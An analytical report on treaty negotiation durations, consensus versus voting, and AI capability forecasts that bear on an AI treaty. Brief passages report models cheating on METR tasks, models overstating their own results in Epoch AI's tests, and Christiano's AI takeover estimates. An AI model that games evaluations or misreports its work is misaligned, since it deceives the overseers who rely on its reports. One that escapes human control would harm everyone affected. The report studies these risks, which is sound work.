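More ambitious agreements seem to take longer. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, examined 198 trade negotiations since 1990. The median was about 21 months, and times ranged from 26 days for India and Sri Lanka to almost 14 years for South Korea and Australia. Lechner and Wüthrich measured ambition by comparing each new agreement with what its members had already accepted in earlier ones. In a 2018 revision, they estimated that an extra 10 percentage points of new commitments added about 279 days to negotiations among democracies. They found no clear effect among other countries, perhaps because leaders there have less to fear from voters.

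Their other results were less stable. Differences between countries' starting positions had no effect on the length of talks in the 2016 draft, but did in the revised version. However, *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* also links deeper provisions to longer talks, and to slower ratification. That is discouraging for an AI treaty, because almost all of its serious commitments would be new to the governments making them.

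Negotiators could save time by giving a treaty an expiry date. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed end took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. The explanation is that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for longer. Some of the difference may instead arise because governments choose temporary agreements for subjects that are easier to negotiate. Still, an expiry date suits AI quite well, because rules written for today's systems may need replacing within a few years.

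### The talks that never finish

Researchers who start from a list of treaties leave out talks that failed or are still running, so their averages measure only how long successful negotiations took. A government about to open talks wants to know how likely they are to produce a treaty by a given date, which these averages don't measure.

Data on failed talks are scarce. Guest was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset on what share of proposed international agreements governments reach. One narrower dataset, from Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), covers failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945.

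*Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) traces every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. The dataset includes only attempts in which governments announced talks and held at least one formal round. Konken counted an attempt as a failure if the parties had not met for at least 18 months and showed no sign of meeting in the next 12.

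By this standard, 46% of the attempts failed. The failed talks lasted 36.6 months on average, while those that succeeded or were still going had lasted 21.8 months. A study of only the successful talks would therefore have reported an average of around 22 months, and a government relying on it would not have known that nearly half of the attempts failed. The failed talks also involved more countries, about ten on average compared with three for the rest.

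UN talks on a plastics treaty are still unfinished. The UN Environment Assembly opened them in March 2022 with a two-year timeline (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). A session in Busan, South Korea, ended without a treaty in December 2024 (PINA, *Plastic pollution treaty negotiations adjourn in Busan, to resume next year*, 2024). The next attempt collapsed in August 2025 after oil-producing countries opposed the proposed terms (Premium Beauty News, *Plastic pollution*).

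The main dispute is over whether to limit how much plastic countries produce. About 100 countries want the treaty to address production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. In 2026 the chair, Julio Cordano, wrote a guide for negotiators that includes optional wording to exclude production limits from the treaty. Environmental groups criticised the guide. One called it a "US and Saudi wish list" and said the chair had favoured the industry.

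The talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, which is the source for all these positions. Cordano thinks a deal is possible there. If governments drop production limits to reach one, they will finish sooner but with a weaker treaty.

The fissile material talks, which aim to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, have been stuck for much longer. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that decides by consensus, agreed on a mandate for the talks in March 1995, but they have never properly started. In 2009 its members adopted a work programme that included the talks, but Pakistan then stopped them from carrying it out. Pakistan objects that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's advantage in existing material.

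The table shows how many months six treaties took from mandate to adoption: the climate convention (17), the Council of Europe's AI convention (25), the Kyoto Protocol (32), the pandemic agreement (41), the Paris Agreement (48) and the High Seas Treaty (96). It also includes two treaties that governments had not adopted by December 2026, one on plastics (57 months after its mandate) and one on fissile material (381 months).

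| | Six adopted treaties | With the two unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to adoption (months) | 36.5 | 44.5 |
| Mean time to adoption (months) | 43 | At least 87 |
| Adopted within 48 months | 5 of 6 | 5 of 8 |

The median rises only a little, to 44.5, and will stay there however long the two unfinished talks continue, because both have already lasted longer than that. The mean at least doubles, almost entirely because of the fissile material talks, and is undefined if those talks never end.

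For anyone trying to meet a deadline, the most useful of the three figures is the share adopted within 48 months, which falls from 83% to 63%. Adding the autonomous weapons talks, which governments expect to continue until late 2028, would lower it to 56% (5 of 9). These cases are hand-picked, so the percentages don't estimate how often UN talks succeed. Konken's 46% is better evidence that failures are common, although it comes from trade talks.

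Statisticians can include unfinished negotiations by recording how long they have lasted so far. The plastics talks, for example, would be recorded as lasting "at least 57 months". The model Moser and Rose used can handle such cases, but their sample contained only signed agreements.

### The fastest treaties

Governments have sometimes made treaties in months. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish scientists detected the fallout two days later. In May the IAEA's board asked government experts to draft two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other afterwards. The experts met for four weeks that summer, and the agency's members adopted both texts on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

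The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was nearly as quick. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft in June 1966, and the General Assembly approved an agreed text that December. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon.

| Treaty | Counted from | Time to adoption (months) | Time to force (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of nuclear accidents | May 1986 | 4 | 5 |
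| Assistance after nuclear accidents | May 1986 | 4 | 9 |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | 6 | 16 |

In both cases much of the drafting was already done. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States, the IAEA developed voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents, published in 1984 and 1985, which the experts in 1986 could turn into treaty language. The Outer Space Treaty took many of its principles from a declaration the General Assembly adopted in December 1963. Counted from that declaration, the treaty took 36 months, close to Simonelli's average.

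The main powers also wanted these agreements. In May 1986 the leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a system of prompt warning. In the 1960s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to pay for an arms race in orbit, where nuclear weapons would have been expensive and of doubtful use.

None of the three treaties asked governments to give up much. Under the Chernobyl conventions, a state must report an accident that could send radiation across a border, but it need not report accidents involving nuclear weapons. A state asked for help must say whether it can provide any, but it may refuse. The Outer Space Treaty allows spy satellites and lets nuclear missiles pass through space on their way to a target. The Chernobyl conventions could also take effect quickly because each needed only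 three states to accept it.

Neither a ready draft nor a disaster is enough to produce a treaty quickly. The United States presented a draft fissile material treaty in 2006, and it made no difference because Pakistan did not want the treaty. The pandemic talks followed a far deadlier disaster than Chernobyl, but the negotiators had to decide what drug companies would give away.

Chernobyl also led to a slower treaty. The two conventions of 1986 did not require anyone to run reactors more safely. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on nuclear safety until June 1994, 98 months after the accident. Even that convention relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

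Bengio and Altman asked for a duty to report serious AI incidents at the Security Council in September 2026. Such a duty would resemble the notification convention. Experts could draft it before the next incident, and governments might then adopt it within months. Limits on how companies train advanced AI would be much more like the fissile material ban, because they would require the leading countries to stop doing something they consider important to their security.

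## Is the consensus rule what makes the talks slow?

The consensus rule can slow talks, but it explains less of the delay than critics of the climate and weapons talks often suggest. Governments that oppose a treaty can also delay it in bodies that vote, as they did with shipping emissions in 2025, and they can refuse to ratify whatever the majority adopts.

### Why more consent takes more time

In 1962 the economists Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent*, asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. The group may take decisions that harm a member, but its members also spend time and effort reaching agreement. If k of the N members must agree, one member's expected cost is

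T(k) = E(k) + D(k)

E(k) is the expected harm from decisions the member opposes, and D(k) is the time and effort needed to reach decisions. E falls as k rises and is zero under unanimity, because the member can then veto anything harmful. D rises with k, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule for this member is the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k).

D rises so steeply because of holdouts. If one member asks for too much under majority rule, the others can seek someone else's vote, but under unanimity they need every member to agree. Buchanan and Tullock predict in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that members' rewards under unanimity would be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". They also count the agreements that the group never reaches as a cost.

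The formula also explains why a government might prefer a slow rule. If a bad decision could do it great harm, E stays high until k is close to N, and the government will accept long talks to keep its veto. Buchanan and Tullock were writing about property rights, but governments seem to think about their weapons in much the same way.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible changes but never enlarge it. Suppose three governments are negotiating a cut in emissions, and there will be no cut if they fail. Their ideal cuts are 10%, 30% and 50%, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. The first government will accept any cut below 20%, because 20% is as far from its ideal as no cut. The second will accept any cut below 60%,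 and the third any cut below 100%. The cut therefore has to be below 20% if all three must agree, but can be anything below 60% if two are enough.

A fourth government that also wants 30% makes no difference under unanimity. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", because its position lies between those of the existing players. But a fourth government that wants only 4% lowers the ceiling to 8%, and one that wants no cut blocks every proposed cut.

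In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this pattern the law of the least ambitious program. When all the important parties must agree, joint action is "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party", as quoted in Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*.

By Underdal's law, a consensus agreement can be only as ambitious as the least willing government will accept. Governments can still agree quickly if they accept that limit, as they did when they left binding targets out of the climate convention and finished it in 17 months. Consensus slows talks mainly when the keener governments insist on more.

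The law also has exceptions. Hovi and Sprinz point out that once an ambitious rule is in place, unanimity protects it, because a single supporter can block its repeal. This could be a problem for AI, because governments would have to keep updating rules written for this year's systems.

### The chance that nobody objects

Consensus among all 193 UN members can look almost impossible. If each state independently has a 98% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.98^193, or about 2%. For an even chance of consensus, each state would need to be about 99.6% likely to accept.

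But governments adopt texts by consensus every year. The calculation leaves out most of what diplomats do. States negotiate in blocs, and members of a bloc usually accept or reject a text together. Negotiators also change the text to win over the states most likely to object, so the probabilities are not fixed.

Staying silent is also easier than voting yes, and a government that objects might annoy its allies or lose a favour later. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) proposes that chairs of the climate talks more explicitly invite reluctant countries to "stand aside", which means letting a decision through without supporting it.

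The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that nobody blocks the text |
|---|---|
| 193 states decide independently, each with a 98% chance of accepting | 2% |
| The same, but nine in ten reluctant states stay silent | 68% |
| The states act as 15 independent blocs, each with a 98% chance of accepting | 74% |
| All states decide alike, with a 98% chance of accepting | 98% |

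The number of states therefore matters less than how many separate positions they hold and how strongly the most reluctant state objects. This fits Tsebelis's point about absorbed players. It may also explain why governments finished the climate convention quickly while the much smaller Conference on Disarmament remains stuck.

### Who gains from delay

Some governments hold out for a better deal, but others don't want one. A government that prefers the present situation gains from every year of talks, even if it expects to lose in the end. If a new rule would cost an oil exporter $500 million a year in lost sales, and obstructing the talks would cost it $100 million a year in lost goodwill, the exporter would gain $400 million from each year of delay.

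Delay could be much more valuable in AI. A government that expects its companies to reach a decisive capability in three years needs only to prolong the argument about definitions until then. It can take part politely throughout and never have to reject a treaty.

Other negotiators may not be able to tell which kind of government they are dealing with. Buchanan and Tullock note that bargainers hide what they really want in order to get more. A government that wants no treaty can behave the same way, asking for one change after another. The others may then spend years offering concessions that would never satisfy it.

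Consensus makes this kind of obstruction easy, because one state can do it without allies. It also lets a state hold up one subject to get its way on another, as Russia did in November 2026 when it blocked the agenda of the autonomous weapons talks over the EU's speaking rights.

Supporters of an agreement can also link issues. In the 1980s, Britain was the member of the European Community least willing to limit pollution from large power stations, and the decision had to be unanimous. According to Hovi and Sprinz, the other governments compensated Britain's former allies until Britain stood alone and gave in. Isolation worked because Britain had to keep dealing with the same governments on many other issues. It would probably work less well on the United States or China, which depend less on other governments' goodwill.

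### How bodies that vote compare

Bodies that vote seem to make more decisions. Among 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011, more majority voting was associated with faster long-run growth in the number of decisions. But this measure counts a routine budget the same as a difficult treaty. Governments may also be more willing to accept voting in organisations where they already agree on most things.

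The EU is the clearest success for voting. Its members let their ministers' council work by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years. Hovi and Sprinz give a smaller example, in which talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars in the late 1980s and governments agreed on an ambitious standard after moving to majority voting.

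However, an EU law binds a government that voted against it, and courts can enforce the law. Outvoting a government on a treaty does not bind that government to the treaty.

Outside the EU, governments often have the right to vote and don't use it. In a database of international environmental agreements cited by Hovi and Sprinz, unanimity or consensus accounted for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules that governments followed in practice. Qualified majority voting accounted for 22% of the formal rules and 8% of those followed in practice. Most other environmental conventions allow a vote as a last resort, but the climate talks do not, according to Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*.

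Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus in a dataset of 219 international organisations. Members of the World Trade Organization could settle most questions by simple majority, but they rarely do. States that expect to lose votes have good reason to insist on consensus, and the others may go along with it to keep them in the organisation.

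Giving a body the right to vote may change little unless its members are willing to use it. The WHO's members could have voted on the pandemic agreement much earlier, but they kept negotiating. Still, the possibility of a vote can speed up talks even if nobody calls one, because an objector who might be outvoted has a reason to compromise early.

Kemp, in *Framework for the future?*, concludes that majority voting would be quicker and more effective than consensus in the climate talks, partly because it would let a large group of countries go ahead without the rest. But *Climate of Consensus* argues that majority voting is not politically viable, although it might be useful for a limited set of issues. It also argues that better chairing could achieve a lot. Kemp may be right about how well voting would work even if the parties never agree to it.

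### The vote that delayed the shipping rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, shows how governments can use a vote to slow a decision. In July 2023 its members set a target of net-zero emissions from international shipping by about 2050. In April 2025 they approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined limits on emissions from ships' fuel with a charge on ships that exceeded them. The vote was 63 to 16, according to *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* (India Shipping News). Under a strict consensus rule, any of the 16 oil-producing states that voted no could have blocked the draft.

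The members met again that October to adopt the framework as an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. On the last day Saudi Arabia called a vote on adjourning for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight states absent, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. China had backed the framework in April but voted for the delay. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported that several other supporters also switched. The Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework.

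The rules made delay easier than adoption. A simple majority could adjourn the meeting, but adopting the amendment required two-thirds of the treaty parties voting. If the same 106 states had split the same way on adoption, the framework would have received 49 votes, short of the 71 it needed.

Even if the vote had succeeded, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the result by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. The adjournment also delayed an unrelated plan to cut air pollution from ships in the North Atlantic, which was due for adoption at the same meeting (Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*).

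The IMO announced that members would use the extra year to "work towards consensus" (IMO, 2025). When they met in spring 2026, the secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told them "we need to rebuild trust" (Riviera, *Kind of back on track*). The framework was largely intact after another round of talks in September (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*).

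In November a working group failed to agree on a text. Several delegations now argued that the part of MARPOL they were amending did not allow mandatory payments. On 30 November the IMO reassigned the day reserved for the adoption vote to an ordinary committee meeting, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

That meeting ended on 4 December with a three-page outline and no vote. Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write guidelines and certify ships later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

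The delay also weakened the rules. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the framework had two sets of emission limits and would have made ships that missed them pay into a fund for developing countries. The outline begins with a single set of limits, at a level not yet decided. It would also let shipping companies invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga objected that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

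Members may resume the adoption session in October 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). If they adopt the rules then, 51 months will have passed since they set the target. That is longer than governments took to adopt the Paris Agreement (48 months) or the pandemic agreement (41), both negotiated by consensus. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned.

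The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries" for the latest delay and says most members backed the framework's core design. That may be true of the December meeting, where nobody counted votes, but a year earlier 57 states had chosen to wait.

The case still offers some support for voting. The April 2025 vote let members approve a draft despite 16 opponents, and the second postponement happened because the IMO did not hold a vote. But the first postponement resulted from a vote, and powerful opponents only had to win over enough governments in the middle.

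### Outvoting the main AI powers

Suppose the UN adopted a treaty limiting dangerous AI training by a large majority, with the United States and China voting against. The treaty might be ready years earlier than one that both accepted. But neither country would have to ratify it, and the UN's scientific panel estimates that together they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Member countries could restrict how companies sold AI services within their borders, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a forbidden system at home.

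On this view, the real obstacle is that states must consent to be bound, which would still be true if the UN abandoned consensus. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, traces Underdal's law to this need for consent and recommends agreements among a few carefully chosen countries. Underdal later narrowed the law, saying that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Hovi and Sprinz observe that even a superpower is not always pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol entered into force without the United States, but the protocol did not limit American emissions.

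Voting could even make restraint less likely, because a majority that doesn't need American or Chinese support can write stricter rules than either country would accept. Negotiators who need everyone's agreement have to find out what terms the reluctant powers would accept. The Council of Europe's members chose to do this when they weakened their AI convention to keep the United States involved, although it had no vote.

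A majority might also not vote for strict rules. Chatham House argues that middle powers are less keen on strict governance because they worry about losing access to the most advanced AI. It adds that many developing countries depend on technology from the United States or China. Either country could threaten to withhold that technology before a vote. The Maritime Executive, citing the Financial Times, reports that the head of the US maritime regulator threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the shipping framework.

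These arguments are convincing when the main AI powers are the ones objecting. They don't apply if the United States and China agree on a limit and another country blocks it, as Russia could under the consensus rule it wants for AI talks. Then a vote could save years without losing any country whose restraint mattered much.

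## How much time do AI forecasts leave?

Saving a few years in a negotiation matters only if AI would otherwise reach a dangerous level during those years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, which would leave governments about a year. The median member of a large expert panel expects AI to outperform most professionals around 2050. The two groups disagree, but they are also forecasting different milestones.

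### What forecasters are predicting

The AI Futures Project forecasts several capability milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

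An AI could pass the coding test and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run, so the research milestone should come later. That milestone is the most urgent one for a treaty, because a company whose AI does the research might reach the remaining milestones very quickly.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the expert panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Its definition counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it is on sale and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The system must also outperform 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. A company could automate its own research with an unreleased system well before anyone sold such a system.

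Each of these milestone forecasts is a probability distribution, so quoting a single year from it can mislead. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that this happens, and on the same assumption experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

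Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance of AGI does not pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the panel reports the medians of separate answers. A government that wants rules in place before AGI should probably care more about the 20% chance by 2039 than about the median.

### How METR measures progress

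METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers fit a curve to the results, which can be written as

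P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is called its 50% time horizon. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times are for people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do an experienced employee's daily work.

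METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026, The Information) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

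The update added much longer tasks, which METR needed. Only five of the 228 tasks in the earlier set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating had also become a problem. In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

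The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

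Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### From "AI 2027" to the November forecast

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

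The AI Futures Project first forecast its Automated Coder by extending METR's time-horizon trend, but nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend's growth will speed up. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter that controls this in the project's model could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters instead of 33 and predicts that 99% of AI research will be automated around 2032. However, it dates from February, before the evidence that later led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast.

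By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to use "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. If uplift minus one grows exponentially, then

months remaining = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for today's uplift (U), 20 for the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives (U*), and 5 months for the doubling time (D). These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would arrive in November 2027. The date depends heavily on D, and the main evidence for D is surveys of Anthropic employees, who may well overrate how much AI helps them.

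Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Both estimates were lower than the model's because Halstead thought the model was overconfident.

Then METR changed the group's forecast. After eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said it would not be surprised if the pace were 1.3 or three times as fast, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

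Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

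Several methods gave similar dates. Simple extrapolations mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, though one based on companies' own estimates of how much AI helps their staff pointed to mid-2028. Among runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate. The group's surprise is a reason to doubt its model as well as its old dates. If the model was so wrong about November 2026, its forecast for 2027 could be wrong too, in either direction.

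### What panels and surveys expect

The expert panel answered its AGI questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before METR's assessment. It also forecast METR's own measure, the longest task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, so its accuracy is partly testable. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, only 18 minutes short of the level the median expert expected nearly eight months later.

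Their long-range dates may therefore also be too late. But forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on software tasks could still be right that AI will take decades to outperform professionals in every occupation.

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to submit one. In February 2026, its median forecast for AGI was 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027, according to the newsletter *AGI Timelines*. In 2020, the median was 2060. Its definition of AGI includes being able to assemble a complicated model car, so forecasters are partly predicting progress in robotics.

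The largest survey of AI researchers is older, from autumn 2023. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But when asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could do every job, so the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on wording.

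### Why the time may be short

Paul Christiano pioneered the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. He also saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*).

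In a podcast interview, Paul Christiano said he thinks that, unless development slows, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026)). He put the chance of an actual takeover at 10% within one year, and near 50% within three if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026)).

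These are one well-informed researcher's judgements. The takeover figures depend on more than AI capabilities, because a takeover would also require AI systems to have harmful goals and people to fail to control them. The one in three chance is more relevant to timing a treaty.

AI has also made rapid progress in mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps does not grow with the number of digits in the data. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to travel between two corners of a many-dimensional shape.

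These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They are less informative about research in general. Mathematicians can check a proof, often by computer, and developers can train AI on problems with checkable answers, but nobody can immediately check whether a new research direction is a good one.

METR's assessment bears more directly on AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks redacted, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic alone.

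### Why it may be longer

Direct tests suggest that AI still cannot do some of the most important parts of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which had prior knowledge of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

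Epoch AI then tested six models on its own staff's work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the main findings.

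METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could fully automate AI research.

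A further objection is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's data with the internal figures that OpenAI and Google report. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as METR's measure, doubling every 3.6 months, it would be only about 18 months behind. Naam's objection is therefore serious mainly because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence compared with several years of METR's measurements.

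The two sets of evidence are compatible, because AI can double the speed of Anthropic's progress by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to try. Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will learn to choose well, and whether progress could become dangerously fast before it does. The November evidence makes automated research in 2027 a serious possibility, but the failures in Epoch's tests make it hard to treat as the expected outcome.

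### What could change during one negotiation

Suppose governments open talks today and METR's measure of task length keeps growing at its current rate. If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months of talks. The table applies this formula to the time three earlier agreements took to be adopted. It uses the current doubling time and the slower ones of four and seven months, the range in the UN scientific panel's first report.

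| Length of talks | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months (climate convention) | 26 times | 19 times | 5 times |
| 41 months (pandemic agreement) | 2,700 times | 1,200 times | 58 times |
| 48 months (Paris Agreement) | 10,300 times | 4,100 times | 116 times |

If AI can initially do tasks that take a person one working week, then after 17 months at the fastest rate it could do tasks that take a person about half a year. After 41 months the tasks would take a person 52 years, and after 48 months nearly 200 years. At the slowest rate, they would take a little over two years after 48 months.

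The 17-month result is at least imaginable, since people carry out six-month projects that METR could in principle time. The 200-year figure has no clear meaning. METR counts work as one task only if people cannot easily split it into independent pieces, and nobody has ever done a 200-year task alone, so there would be no human time to compare with the AI's.

Growth may slow well before then. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect companies to add computing power and staff more slowly than they have so far, not counting any help from AI. Developers train models on long tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they may also run short of these. But AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the doubling time, and then even the first column would be too low.

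Judging by the example, a text that defines dangerous systems by what AI can do when talks begin will probably be out of date by the time it is adopted, even at the slowest rate in the table.

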